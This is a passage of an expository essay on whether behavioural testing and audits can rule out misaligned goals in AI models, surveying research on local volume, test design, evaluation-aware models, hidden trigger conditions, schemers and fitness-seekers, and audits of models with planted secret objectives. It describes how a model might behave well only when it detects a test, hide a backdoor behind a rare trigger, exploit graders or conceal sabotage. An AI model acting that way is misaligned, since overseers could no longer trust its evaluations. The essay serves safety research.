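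How well guess and check generalises also depends on the network's design. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) study matrix factorisation, a simple problem that theorists often use in place of a full network. They prove that guess and check generalises worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. We therefore can't assume that guess and check agrees with training for one network just because it does for another.

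The volume hypothesis is also hard to apply to goals because, as Pakman and colleagues point out, whether a solution generalises well depends on the new data we test it on. Even if solutions that do well on ordinary CoinRun levels fill nearly all the space that fits the training data, we don't know how that space is divided between agents whose goal is to get the coin and agents whose goal is to reach the end.

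### Measuring the volume around one network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) try to measure how much of parameter space behaves like one particular network. They call this the network's local volume, and define it as the probability that parameters drawn at random, usually from the distribution used to initialize the network, would land in its neighbourhood. The neighbourhood contains every setting of the parameters that can be reached in a straight line from the trained network without its predictions changing by more than a chosen amount, usually 0.01 nats on average. They measure the change by KL divergence, which is the extra length needed to encode the original network's outputs with a code based on the altered network's predictions.

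Researchers estimate the volume by choosing a random direction and searching along it for the distance r at which the network's behaviour has changed by the permitted amount. For a network with n parameters, the ordinary volume of the neighbourhood is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions. They then correct for how likely each parameter setting is under the starting distribution.

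For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8),

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to guessing a particular atom in the observable universe correctly 4.5 million times in a row.

The figure is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter. Listing every parameter at 32 bits each would take only about a billion bits, so this is a very inefficient description of the network. One reason may be that training moves parameters to values that were unlikely at the start. Another is that the method tends to understate the volume, often by millions of orders of magnitude.

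Measuring the distance to a neighbourhood's edge in random directions underestimates its volume because the neighbourhood is much longer in some directions than in others. Suppose it is an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius √10, or about 3.16. But a random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the edge, so nearly every measurement gives about 1.41. With 1,000 parameters, the volume estimate is then too low by a factor of (3.16/1.41)^1,000, or about 10^352. The average over all directions would still be correct, but it depends on rare directions that a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand will almost certainly miss.

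Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling more often in directions where behaviour changes slowly, which they identify from data that a common training method already collects. A serious overestimate is very unlikely, so when two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is usually the better one. The improved version gives clearly larger volume estimates, but nobody knows how close they are to the truth. We should therefore treat the figure for Pythia as a rough lower limit on the probability.

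They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each, one trained normally and one poisoned to do badly on new images. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller volume, even when measured on clean training images, where the two networks behaved almost identically. This fits the volume hypothesis and suggests that local volume could reveal a hidden difference between networks. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for roughly the first 30,000 steps of training, probably because the poisoning slowed its learning. Volume generally shrinks as a network learns, so a small volume can reflect more learning as well as poor generalisation.

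Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, has a related measure called the learning coefficient. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within c of the trained network's loss. As c approaches zero, V(c) shrinks roughly in proportion to c^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. For example, if two parameters a and b add a² + b² to the loss, the settings within c form a disc with area πc, so λ is 1. If the loss depends only on a, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √c, so λ is 1/2. A lower coefficient means fewer parameters need exact values.

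In this theory, if two regions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower coefficient gains weight as the amount of data grows. But as jacob_drori points out in an online discussion, multiplying a region's volume by a constant doesn't change its coefficient. One region could be a million times larger than another at every tolerance and still have the same coefficient, so we can't determine a region's weight from the coefficient alone.

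Local volume has been less useful for finding bad goals than its inventors hoped. EleutherAI, which developed the method, tested it on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. On average, small changes to the parameters disturbed these models slightly less than aligned ones, the opposite of what the group expected, and the method was mediocre at telling the two kinds apart. Adding noise to the models' internal signals instead of their parameters worked much better.

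In another test, the group tried to detect unusual inputs by treating a small volume as a warning sign. This method scored 0.38, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best simple method based on internal signals scored about 0.76. The group had also used local volume to study the built-in biases of random networks, and describes those results as negative too. It has no plans to continue this line of research.

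### What it would take to weigh a goal

Nobody has measured the weight of a goal, only the weights of networks and behaviours. To rule out goals, we want a goal's weight to be the probability that a given training process ends in a network with that goal. Local volume doesn't give us this because it covers only one neighbourhood. Our two coin-seekers with different phone books would be in different neighbourhoods, so we would have to add up the weights of all such agents.

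A single neighbourhood can also contain more than one goal. The rival goal we considered earlier, which affects one token in a million, would change the average by only 0.00001 nats, a thousandth of what Scherlis and Belrose usually allow. Their test for Pythia used only about 11,000 tokens, which might not include any that the rival affects. We could choose inputs on which the two goals conflict, but only if we already knew about the rival.

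Precision is another obstacle. In Carlsmith's example, scheming goals outnumber the others by 2^100 to one, or about 30 orders of magnitude. The estimate for Pythia involves 360 million orders of magnitude, so detecting a difference of 30 by subtracting one such estimate from another would require accuracy to about one part in 12 million. Selecting one of 2^50 concepts as a goal would make a difference of only 15 orders of magnitude. Estimating the ratio of two goals' weights directly, without measuring either in full, would be more practical.

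We would also need a way to decide whether any given network has the goal. For CoinRun, it might be good enough to move the coin and see whether the agent still goes to it. For a language model, a reliable way to recognise its goal would solve much of the problem that the weights were supposed to help with.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the share of starting points from which training leads to a particular behaviour, which would account for the effect of training as well as the size of each region. The simplest way to estimate this share is to train the same kind of network many times from different starting points and record the results. If a goal never appears in 300 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require about 3 million runs.

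A few hundred training runs are feasible for a small CoinRun agent but not for a leading language model, where developers would have to extrapolate from smaller models that might not be capable of scheming. Where repeated training is feasible, it can, unlike a list, limit the total weight of goals that nobody has thought of, as long as the tests can detect when a network's goal isn't on the list.

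## Turning a bounded set into a list of tests

Fifty perfect yes-or-no tests can single out one of 2^50 candidate goals, but so far we have mostly assumed that such tests exist. Whether they do depends on how the candidates differ and which situations an evaluator can build.

### Halving the list

The obvious strategy is to choose the test that most evenly splits the remaining candidates by their predictions, discard every candidate whose prediction was wrong, and repeat until only one is left. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyzes when this strategy needs few tests.

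Two small families of goals show the range of possibilities. Suppose a CoinRun agent plays only seven levels, numbered 1 to 7, and we can see whether it gets or avoids the coin in each. In the cut-off family, the agent either always gets the coin or starts avoiding it at one of the seven levels and avoids it in every later level, which makes eight goals. In the exception family, the agent avoids the coin in exactly one level or in none, which also makes eight goals. "Always get the coin" belongs to both families.

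To find a goal in the cut-off family, we first test the agent on level 4. If it avoids the coin there, it started avoiding coins at level 1, 2, 3 or 4. If it gets the coin, it starts avoiding them at level 5, 6 or 7, or never does. Four goals remain either way, and two more tests leave one. In the exception family, testing level 4 leaves one goal if the agent avoids the coin but seven if it doesn't, and no other level does better. If the agent always gets the coin, we have to test all seven levels to identify its goal.

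Nowak gives a similar pair of examples. Finding one of N possible thresholds on a line takes about log2 N tests, but finding one of N non-overlapping intervals takes about N, whatever the strategy. However, log2 N tests are enough if we can ask whether the right interval lies in a chosen stretch of the line. Likewise, three answers would identify the right member of the exception family if we could ask questions such as whether the agent would avoid the coin in any of levels 1 to 4. We can't ask such questions by watching the agent play, because it plays one level at a time.

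Between these extremes, the number of tests depends mostly on how much of the line each candidate covers. Suppose there are 2^50 intervals, which may overlap, and each covers between a tenth and nine tenths of the line. Nowak's theorem then guarantees that about 330 tests are enough. If the intervals can be as short as a thousandth of the line, the guaranteed number rises to about 35,000, and if they can be as short as a millionth, it rises to 35 million.

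Noisy answers increase the number of tests needed. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, Nowak's analysis shows that we can repeat each of 50 tests 54 times, take the majority answer for each, and be 99% confident of the result. Nowak also describes a more efficient method that reduces a candidate's weight after a wrong prediction instead of discarding the candidate. Both methods assume that errors are independent. If an agent never recognises coins in dark levels, repeating a dark level gives the same misleading answer.

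Halving always ends with one survivor, even if the true goal was never on the list, because we only choose tests for which some remaining candidate predicts each possible answer. So if one of 2^50 candidates survives 50 tests, that alone is weak evidence that it is the true goal.

Nowak suggests a safeguard that uses only a third of the tests for halving. In another third, we test the candidates in random situations and pick the one with the fewest errors. We use the rest to choose between the winner from halving and the winner from random testing, in situations where the two disagree. With 30,000 tests, the expected error rate of the final choice is at most one percentage point above that of the better winner. If the final choice still makes many errors in the random situations, the list of candidates is probably missing something.

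### Confirming one goal

An evaluator testing for a particular goal may need fewer tests than one searching for an unknown goal. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) study a teacher who knows the right candidate and chooses examples until only that candidate fits them. The teaching dimension of a list of candidates is the number of examples the teacher needs for the hardest one.

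For example, suppose the candidates are rectangles on a 20-by-20 grid, and each test shows whether one point is inside the rectangle. There are 44,100 rectangles, so finding an unknown one takes at least 16 tests in the worst case. Confirming that it is a particular rectangle takes at most six, however large the grid is. We check that two opposite corners are inside, and that the points just beyond the two edges that meet at each of those corners are outside.

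The table compares finding a goal with confirming one in larger versions of our two families, each with 2^50 goals. The figures for finding a goal are worst-case.

| Task | Cut-off family | Exception family |
|---|---|---|
| Find an unknown goal | 50 tests | 2^50 − 1 tests |
| Confirm "always get the coin" | 1 test | 2^50 − 1 tests |
| Confirm any other goal | 1 or 2 tests | 1 test |

In the cut-off family, an agent that gets the coin in the last level must have the goal of always getting it. In the exception family, if the agent avoids a coin, we know which exception its goal has, but we can confirm that there is no exception only by running every test.

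Goldman and Kearns use a list with the same structure as the exception family to show that the teaching dimension can reach its maximum, one less than the number of candidates. They also prove that whenever a list reaches this maximum, there is one candidate whose removal reduces the teaching dimension to one. Unfortunately, in the exception family that candidate is the intended goal.

The exception family has a VC dimension of only 1, because none of its goals avoids two coins. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) explains that the number of random examples a learner needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension. A modest number of random levels can therefore show that the agent rarely avoids the coin, but not that it never does. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes an infinite family, also with a VC dimension of 1, in which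 no finite set of examples can confirm any member.

A cooperative teacher could get around this problem. If the teacher always points out an exception when there is one, a learner who hears of none can conclude that there are none. This is called recursive teaching, and it would let us confirm "always get the coin" without any tests. But it works only if we have reason to expect the network to reveal its exceptions.

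A test covers a rival if the rival and the favoured goal predict different answers. When there are many kinds of rivals, we want the smallest set of tests that covers them all. Goldman and Kearns show that finding this set is computationally hard in general. However, repeatedly choosing the test that covers the most remaining rivals gives a set that is larger by at most a logarithmic factor. In CoinRun, the first test chosen this way would probably be moving the coin to the middle of a level, which covers several rivals.

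### A driving test for robots

*Value Alignment Verification*, by Brown and colleagues, gives conditions under which a short test can confirm that a robot's reward is aligned with a person's. Both rewards must be weighted sums of the same known features, and the robot must be rational, meaning that it always takes a best action for its own reward. The alternatives to the person's reward are then all the other weights the robot might give those features. There are infinitely many, but a few questions can rule out all the misaligned ones.

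In the earlier example of three paths, suppose a person gives a coin 2 points and subtracts 1 for a muddy step. This makes the middle path (one coin and one muddy step) better than the short path (neither) and the long path (two coins and four muddy steps). A robot that adds c for a coin and subtracts m for a muddy step is certain to choose the middle path if

c > m and c < 3m.

The weights that satisfy both conditions are aligned with the person's in the sense defined earlier, and together they form the aligned reward set.

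A larger environment gives one inequality for every comparison between a best action and a worse one, but many of these are redundant. If we add a fourth path with three coins and nine muddy steps, the new condition is c < 4m, which follows from c < 3m. We only need to test the conditions that form the boundary of the set.

Brown and colleagues prove that four kinds of query make efficient exact verification possible.

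| What we ask the robot for | How this works in the example |
|---|---|
| Its weights | We ask for c and m and check both conditions |
| Its rewards in particular states | The rewards for a coin and for a muddy step give us c and m |
| The total reward it expects | The totals for the middle and long paths are c − m and 2c − 4m, so we can solve for c and m |
| Its preferences between paths | We ask whether it strictly prefers the middle path to the short one, and to the long one |

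Watching the robot's actions isn't enough for exact verification, because the path it takes might be tied with another. If c = 3 and m = 1, for example, the robot could take the middle path in every test and the long path afterwards. A robot that doesn't care about coins or mud could do the same. Asking the robot which path it prefers exposes these ties, because it can answer that it has no preference. For robots that reveal only their actions, Brown and colleagues propose heuristic tests and try them in gridworlds and a driving simulation.

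We can learn much more from actions if we design the environment. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially constructed environments can be enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and rewards.

Gambles show how this is possible. Suppose there are ten states, and the person gives the best one a reward of 1, the worst one 0, and a third state 0.6. In the first environment, an agent in the third state can either stay there forever or take a gamble. The gamble permanently sends it to the best state with probability 0.59 and to the worst state otherwise. The second environment is the same except that the probability is 0.61.

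If the agent refuses the first gamble and accepts the second, its own reward for the third state must be between 0.59 and 0.61, on a scale where the person's best and worst states count as 1 and 0. Each environment can offer a gamble in each of the eight intermediate states, so we need to observe 16 choices. By the earlier tolerance calculation, an agent that makes all 16 correctly loses at most 2% of the largest possible total reward, whatever the odds of moving between the states.

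Finding an unknown reward this precisely would take about 45 bits, so confirming the expected one takes considerably less work. But even this test is reliable only if the agent cares which state it is in, since an indifferent agent could pass by luck.

### Later versions of the test

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) presents a method for choosing both environments and questions. It was designed to teach a reward to an agent, but an evaluator faces a similar choice. The method treats the task as a covering problem: it first selects environments that reveal different constraints on the reward, then looks for a small set of questions within each environment that covers those constraints. The aim is a reward that works in every environment on a given list. Doing well in environments outside the list is very difficult without some assumptions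 about them.

In *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein test an agent's explanations as well as its behaviour. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from recordings of drivers stopping for people with dogs. Four rewards fit these recordings equally well, so the car could have learned to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag.

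Suppose a self-driving car has learned to stop for pedestrians with dogs. We show it a person walking a dog and measure how much each feature contributed to its reward. If the dog contributed little, the car may not stop for a stray, and we learn this without putting a stray in front of it.

For linear rewards, the explanation can be the list of weights, so a single correct explanation from a person determines the intended reward. If the person can only say which of two randomly generated explanations is better, seven such answers remove 99% of the ambiguity. In five small simulated domains, this kind of feedback improved predictions in unfamiliar states.

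These explanations are reliable because a program calculates them directly from the reward function. A language model can also generate text about its goals or preferences when asked, but nothing guarantees that this text matches whatever drives the model's behaviour.

Most of the other assumptions also fail for language models. Nobody has a complete list of the features that might matter to a language model's goals, and a missing feature can make the test useless. If we test a CoinRun agent's weights for coins and mud but leave out "this is level 7,412", the agent can pass and still avoid the coin in that level. Language models also make mistakes and choose words partly at random, so they aren't rational in the required sense. Few people could write down their own values as a list of weights. A model's goal may also change with its prompt, so a test result may not hold afterwards.

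### When behaviour depends on signs of being tested

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers models that may behave differently when something suggests they are in a test. An evaluation regime, E, is a test procedure with a finite set of possible interactions. A hypothesis, θ, specifies how the model would behave in every possible interaction, inside or outside the test. It could take the form of a reward function, a set of preferences or a list of rules. Each hypothesis gives a policy

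π_θ(a | h, z),

which is the probability of action a after the interaction so far, h, and a signal, z. The signal is anything the model can observe that carries information about whether it is in a test, such as the format of a prompt. Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on such a signal. The model doesn't have to understand what a test is.

Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under E if they give the same probability to every result the evaluator could observe. A hypothesis is verifiable under E if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it.

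The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on the signal.
- Two different hypotheses have the same policy in every interaction that the test can include, but different policies elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test with that regime can distinguish the two hypotheses. If a model passes, the evaluator can conclude only that its policy is one of those that would pass. In the proof, the probability of any test result is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's choices and the model's choices, averaged over the possible signals. These factors are the same under both hypotheses, so the probability of the result is also the same.

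The theorem's conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption. Our exception family satisfies that assumption without any signal if we test every level except level 5. The theorem therefore can't show that a real model has a harmful rival goal, or how much weight to give that possibility. Santos-Grueiro says explicitly that the result is conditional, and doesn't claim that tests are useless or that models that pass them are deceptive.

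The results of random tests normally put an upper limit on how often a model will misbehave in later use, provided that the test situations and the later ones come from the same source. This condition fails if the signal lets the model recognise tests. More tests of the same kind, however many, then provide no evidence about how it behaves when the signal is absent.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross a lava field by a bridge. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in tests, but only half the time in later use. One agent avoids the lava in either case, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the two agents failed at nearly the same rate (0.009% and 0.008%), but in later use the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%. An evaluator who thought to remove the guardrails would have noticed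 the difference at once, but a real model could respond to any of countless signals. Santos-Grueiro also demonstrates the effect in a small language model, which followed one policy when its instructions described an evaluation and another when they described ordinary use.

The paper also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change between tests and later use. Suppose the two are equally likely, and everything the model observes gives it I bits of information about which one it is in. Then the probability of any action can differ between them by at most

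√(2I).

If I is 0.005, for example, the difference is at most 0.1. For an action that never occurs in tests, the inequality behind this result gives a tighter limit of 2I, or 0.01 here.

Keeping such an action rarer than one in a million would require I to be less than 0.0000005 bits. This is hard to meet, because any difference between test questions and real requests can serve as a signal. Testing a model on copies of real requests should help, although the copies might differ from new requests in ways nobody has noticed.

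### Short goals that are hard to test

A goal can be short and still be almost impossible to detect by testing. Suppose an agent normally pursues goal A but switches to goal B under a certain condition. If A and B each take 50 bits to describe and the condition takes 64, the whole description takes 164 bits, plus a few to join the parts. If every test could halve the list of 2^164 such descriptions, we would need only 164 tests.

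But suppose the condition is that a 64-digit binary number on the screen matches one particular number. If the number on the screen is random, each test meets this condition with probability 2^−64. Even at a billion tests per second, it would take 585 years on average to see the agent switch goals once. Until then, the agent would behave exactly like one that always pursues A.

The sample bound from earlier doesn't help here. With about 119,000 random tests, we could be 99% confident of having ruled out every goal of up to 164 bits that errs in more than one situation in a thousand, but this agent errs in only about one situation in 18 billion billion.

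Other conditions that take about as many bits to specify are far easier to test for. Suppose the agent switches goals when an odd number of the digits in certain positions are 1. Choosing the positions also takes 64 bits, but half of all numbers meet the condition. We can rule out every condition of this form with 64 tests, each showing the agent a number with a single 1 in a different position.

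Goldman and Kearns prove a general result that covers this case. The exclusive-or of two yes-or-no rules answers yes when exactly one of them does. If the exclusive-or of any two candidates is also a candidate, every test that removes any rival removes at least half of the remaining ones.

A condition can also combine several of a network's concepts. Suppose the agent switches goals when five particular concepts out of 10,000 are all present. Specifying those five takes about 60 bits. A test situation that contains a random half of the 10,000 concepts has about a one in 32 chance of including all five. If it contains only 100 random concepts, the chance is about one in 11 billion. The table shows how many tests each kind of condition requires.

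| Condition for switching goals | Bits | Chance that a random test meets it | Tests to rule out every condition of this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number matches exactly | 64 | 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| An odd number of chosen digits are 1 | 64 | 1 in 2 | 64 |
| Five concepts are present, with 5,000 in each situation | 60 | 1 in 32 | about 1,450 |
| Five concepts are present, with 100 in each situation | 60 | 1 in 11 billion | about 500 billion |

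The figures for concepts are for 99% confidence, and the whole table assumes that we can tell from the agent's behaviour when it is pursuing B. Packing many concepts into one situation tests many possible conditions at once, like asking Nowak's question about a whole stretch of the line. This doesn't work for exact matches, since the screen can't show two different numbers in the same place. It also fails if the condition requires some concepts to be absent.

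We could instead argue, as we did for the coin goals with exceptions, that rare switches have little weight in total. But this works only if the weights suit the way the network was trained, and it does little to rule out a network that someone deliberately trained to respond to a secret number.

### Access beyond behaviour

Looking inside a network could let us answer questions that we can't answer by testing its behaviour. For instance, if we showed that no information about the level number reaches the part of a CoinRun agent that chooses its actions, we would rule out every goal that makes an exception for a numbered level, without having to play any of those levels.

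Santos-Grueiro proposes adding the network's internal activity to the record of each test. This can distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same actions if they predict different internal activity in at least some of the tested interactions. For example, a model that checks every prompt for signs of a test might show traces of that check even when it behaves well.

A rarely used exception might leave no such traces. Suppose a single ReLU unit detects the secret 64-digit number. It outputs zero for every other number, so it would look like a dead unit in a record of ordinary tests. Someone who examined the parameters could still notice the unit's incoming and outgoing weights and work out what would activate it. Removing every unit that stays inactive in tests would remove this exception, but it might also remove useful knowledge that the network rarely uses. Neither approach is sure to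 work if the detection is spread across many units that also have other functions.

Internal evidence can also point to the wrong goal, as the critic in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent did. To rule out a goal using internal evidence, we have to show that the part of the network we are reading controls the behaviour we care about. Santos-Grueiro claims that behavioural evidence alone isn't enough, but doesn't claim that current methods can reliably show this control.

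Evaluators may also be able to control what a network receives after testing. Suppose a filter sets all but the last 20 binary digits of the number on the screen to zero before the agent sees it. Only about a million different numbers can then reach the agent, and we can test every one. The agent might still have a secret number stored in its parameters, but if it passes all these tests, no number that gets through the filter will make it switch goals.

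## Applying the bounds to a real network

We can now estimate how much testing it would take to rule out every rival goal for two language models. One is Pythia 31M, the small model whose local volume Scherlis and Belrose estimated. The other is a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) provides a realistic figure for how much testing developers do. It used the same settings as the audits that the AI company Anthropic runs before releasing a model. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of simulated conversations and tasks, starting from about 700 different instructions. If a reviewer gives each transcript a yes-or-no verdict, one audit provides at most 2,100 bits. The last column of the table shows how many audits of this size it would take to single out one candidate if every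 verdict halved the list.

| Network | What we count | Bits | Status of the figure | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 31M | Parameter settings, at 16 bits each | 5.0 × 10^8 | Proved | 240,000 |
| Pythia 31M | Capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter | 1.1 × 10^8 | Measured on similar models | 53,000 |
| Pythia 31M | Local volume | 1.2 × 10^9 | Measured, accuracy unknown | 570,000 |
| Trillion parameters | Parameter settings, at 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10^13 | Proved | 7.6 billion |
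| Trillion parameters | Capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.6 × 10^12 | Assumed to carry over | 1.7 billion |
| Trillion parameters | Pointers to 2^50 concepts | 50 | Assumed | 0.02 |

The capacity rows can't replace the storage rows as upper limits, because measured capacity is only a lower limit. The figure for the trillion-parameter model is also an extrapolation, since that model is 50,000 times larger than the largest model whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured.

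The local volume figure can't improve the upper limit either, because it gives a description of 1.2 × 10^9 bits, while copying Pythia's file identifies the network in 5.0 × 10^8 bits. Part of the excess may come from parameters that training moved to unlikely values. For example, if the starting values follow a bell curve, moving one parameter from the centre to ten standard deviations away lowers the probability density by a factor of e^50. That adds about 72 bits for this parameter, while the file uses only 16 bits for it.

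A looser definition of "the same behaviour" doesn't solve this. Scherlis and Belrose found that the estimated volume grows roughly as the permitted change in predictions to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters. Letting Pythia's predictions change by 1 nat per token instead of 0.01 reduces the total by about 100 million bits, to 1.1 billion, which is still more than twice the size of the file.

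Only the figure in the last row of the table is small enough for a real audit, and it depends entirely on assuming that the model's goal is a pointer to one of its concepts. Without that assumption, the figure goes back up to trillions of bits.

An audit may provide even fewer than 50 bits, because predictable verdicts carry little information. If one transcript in a thousand shows misbehaviour, each verdict carries about 0.011 bits on average, so all 2,100 verdicts provide about 24 bits. If every transcript is clean, we can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about one in 700 similar situations. This assumes that the transcripts are independent, and three transcripts that start from the same instruction probably aren't.

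The transcripts' text contains much more information than the verdicts. If each transcript has 10,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, an audit could in principle supply 3.5 × 10^8 bits. That exceeds Pythia's estimated capacity but is only 0.002% of the trillion-parameter model's storage. Most of the information in the transcripts would concern the model's language and knowledge rather than its goal.

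We can't subtract a set number of bits for the limits from depth and training data, because their effect depends on which goals are on the list.

### Sorting goals by how training selects them

In practice, instead of trying to list 2^50 goals, some analysts ask which motivations would do best in training and sort those into families. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) does this with the behavioural selection model, which assumes that training strengthens the parts of a network that produced the favoured behaviour.

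To use the model, we draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each event to the events it causes. Suppose a coding agent's reward depends on how many tests its program passes and how highly a grader rates its answer. The agent's actions affect both the test results and the rating. The reward determines which tendencies training strengthens, and therefore which ones influence the agent's behaviour after release. That influence has consequences in the world, such as money, power or paperclips.

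We then find what an agent wants on this graph and ask how it relates to gaining influence after release. Fitness-seekers want that influence itself or a close cause of it, such as reward. Schemers want something that the influence would help bring about. Kludges want a mixture of more distant causes, which together lead to the behaviour that training favours most. An agent that only wants its code to pass correct tests can lose points when a test is faulty, so it isn't a perfect kludge. If it also wants to pass faulty tests and please the grader, in the right proportions, it can score as well as an agent that wants reward.

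All three families behave almost identically in training, so Redwood Research says that other factors, such as a preference for simple goals, determine which of them emerges, "if any". It calls the families "central but non-exhaustive", and motivations outside them are easy to find. The intended motivation is often outside them, because an agent that refuses to exploit a faulty test scores slightly less than the maximum. Training could still produce such an agent, since it doesn't always find the highest-scoring behaviour. An agent might also want a high number in the file that logs its rewards. That number normally rises and falls with the reward, but it neither causes training to favour the agent nor results from training favouring it.

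The family of schemers includes models with almost any long-term goal, because influence after release would help achieve nearly all such goals. If one in a thousand of our 2^50 concepts could serve as a long-term goal, there would be about a trillion possible schemers. Grouping them into one family doesn't reduce the number of possible goals.

This can still be useful, because an evaluator doesn't need to know which long-term goal a schemer has. Most of these goals give it a reason to seek lasting power, so evidence that a model wouldn't seek it would count against all of those goals at once. That evidence is hard to get from a model that has a reason to hide what it would do.

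The fitness-seekers are also more varied than their name suggests. One kind wants reward over the whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another wants the return on its current action, which is the total discounted reward from that action onwards:

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

Suppose the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Every action's return then equals the episode's reward, so no amount of this training can distinguish the two kinds. Redwood Research thinks the second kind might be less dangerous, since this kind of agent doesn't care whether its other actions succeed, and it would be nearly impossible to take over the world with one action.

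A third kind aims to be deployed, even if this means giving up reward. An "honest test" could help here. Developers truthfully offer an AI control of its own training inside an isolated system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The table shows what we might expect if the AI believes the offer.

| What the AI wants | Family | Likely response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests and pleasing graders | Kludge | Depends on the mixture |
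| Reward in the current episode | Fitness-seeker | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| To be deployed | Fitness-seeker | Declines, to avoid being rejected |
| Paperclips in the distant future | Schemer | Declines, to avoid being rejected |

An AI that declines could also have the intended goal. Declining can therefore be evidence against reward-seeking, but it doesn't distinguish the intended goal from the rival goals that an AI would have the most reason to hide. Even that evidence depends on what the AI believes, since a reward-seeker might decline because it expects the developers to interrupt. Redwood Research warns that training a model to pass such tests may teach it to distrust the offer, or may turn a visible reward-seeker into something harder to detect.

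Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) adds that much of the danger comes from AIs that are only partly fitness-seeking. Suppose a model's motivation mixes the intended goal with the three families, and we measure each share in tenths. There are 286 possible mixtures, and ruling out the three that consist entirely of one rival family leaves 283. A model that mostly has the intended goal could pass nearly every test and still cheat when a task is hard to check.

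The same essay argues that a model's motivations can change after release. One copy might develop an ambitious goal during a long task and spread it to others through shared memory. One such case might be enough. If the chance is one in a million per task, we should expect about ten cases in ten million tasks, but an audit of 2,100 transcripts would have only about a 0.2% chance of including one.

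### Finding goals that someone planted

Nobody knows the true goal of an ordinary language model, so it's hard to check whether an audit got the right answer. Researchers get around this by planting a goal in a model and asking auditors who don't know the goal to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective. The teams had to come up with the right hypothesis and gather evidence for it, because they had no complete list of possible objectives to work through.

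AI agents did worse on the same problem. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. If agents succeeded independently, four of them would have a 43% chance of at least one success, so the pooled agents may have made the same mistakes, or may have failed to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Anthropic also made an openly available version of the model and found that simple methods that relied only on conversation didn't uncover its objective, although Anthropic didn't run a full game with auditors.

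*AuditBench* extends this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some models flatter the user in ordinary conversation, while others show their behaviour only in particular contexts, such as by praising the work of Anthropic's researchers but not other people's. Further training taught the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any guess was right.

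The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which wrote many varied openings for the model to continue. On the most difficult group of models, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small add-on that makes models report what they have learned, and reports a 59% success rate on the same benchmark, against 53% for the next-best method. The improvement may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool.

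If the investigator had known the 14 possible behaviours, it could have named any ten of them without asking the model anything and been right 71% of the time, a higher success rate than it achieved with any of the tools tested. Most of the difficulty was therefore in thinking of the right candidate. Sheshadri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the transcripts. When the model had cheated on programming tests, for example, one tool pointed to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

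Treutlein and colleagues gave their auditor the narrower task of determining whether each of five models had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work. Three had, and two were harmless. A human researcher using an automated agent's results classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary and average scores alone identified only one saboteur. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so this audit was easier than auditing a model that conceals its goal.

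Knowing what to look for doesn't always help this much. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a hidden loyalty to one politician in a model. Auditors using standard questioning methods found the loyalty only when they knew who the politician was, and rarely even then.

### The closest experiment to elimination

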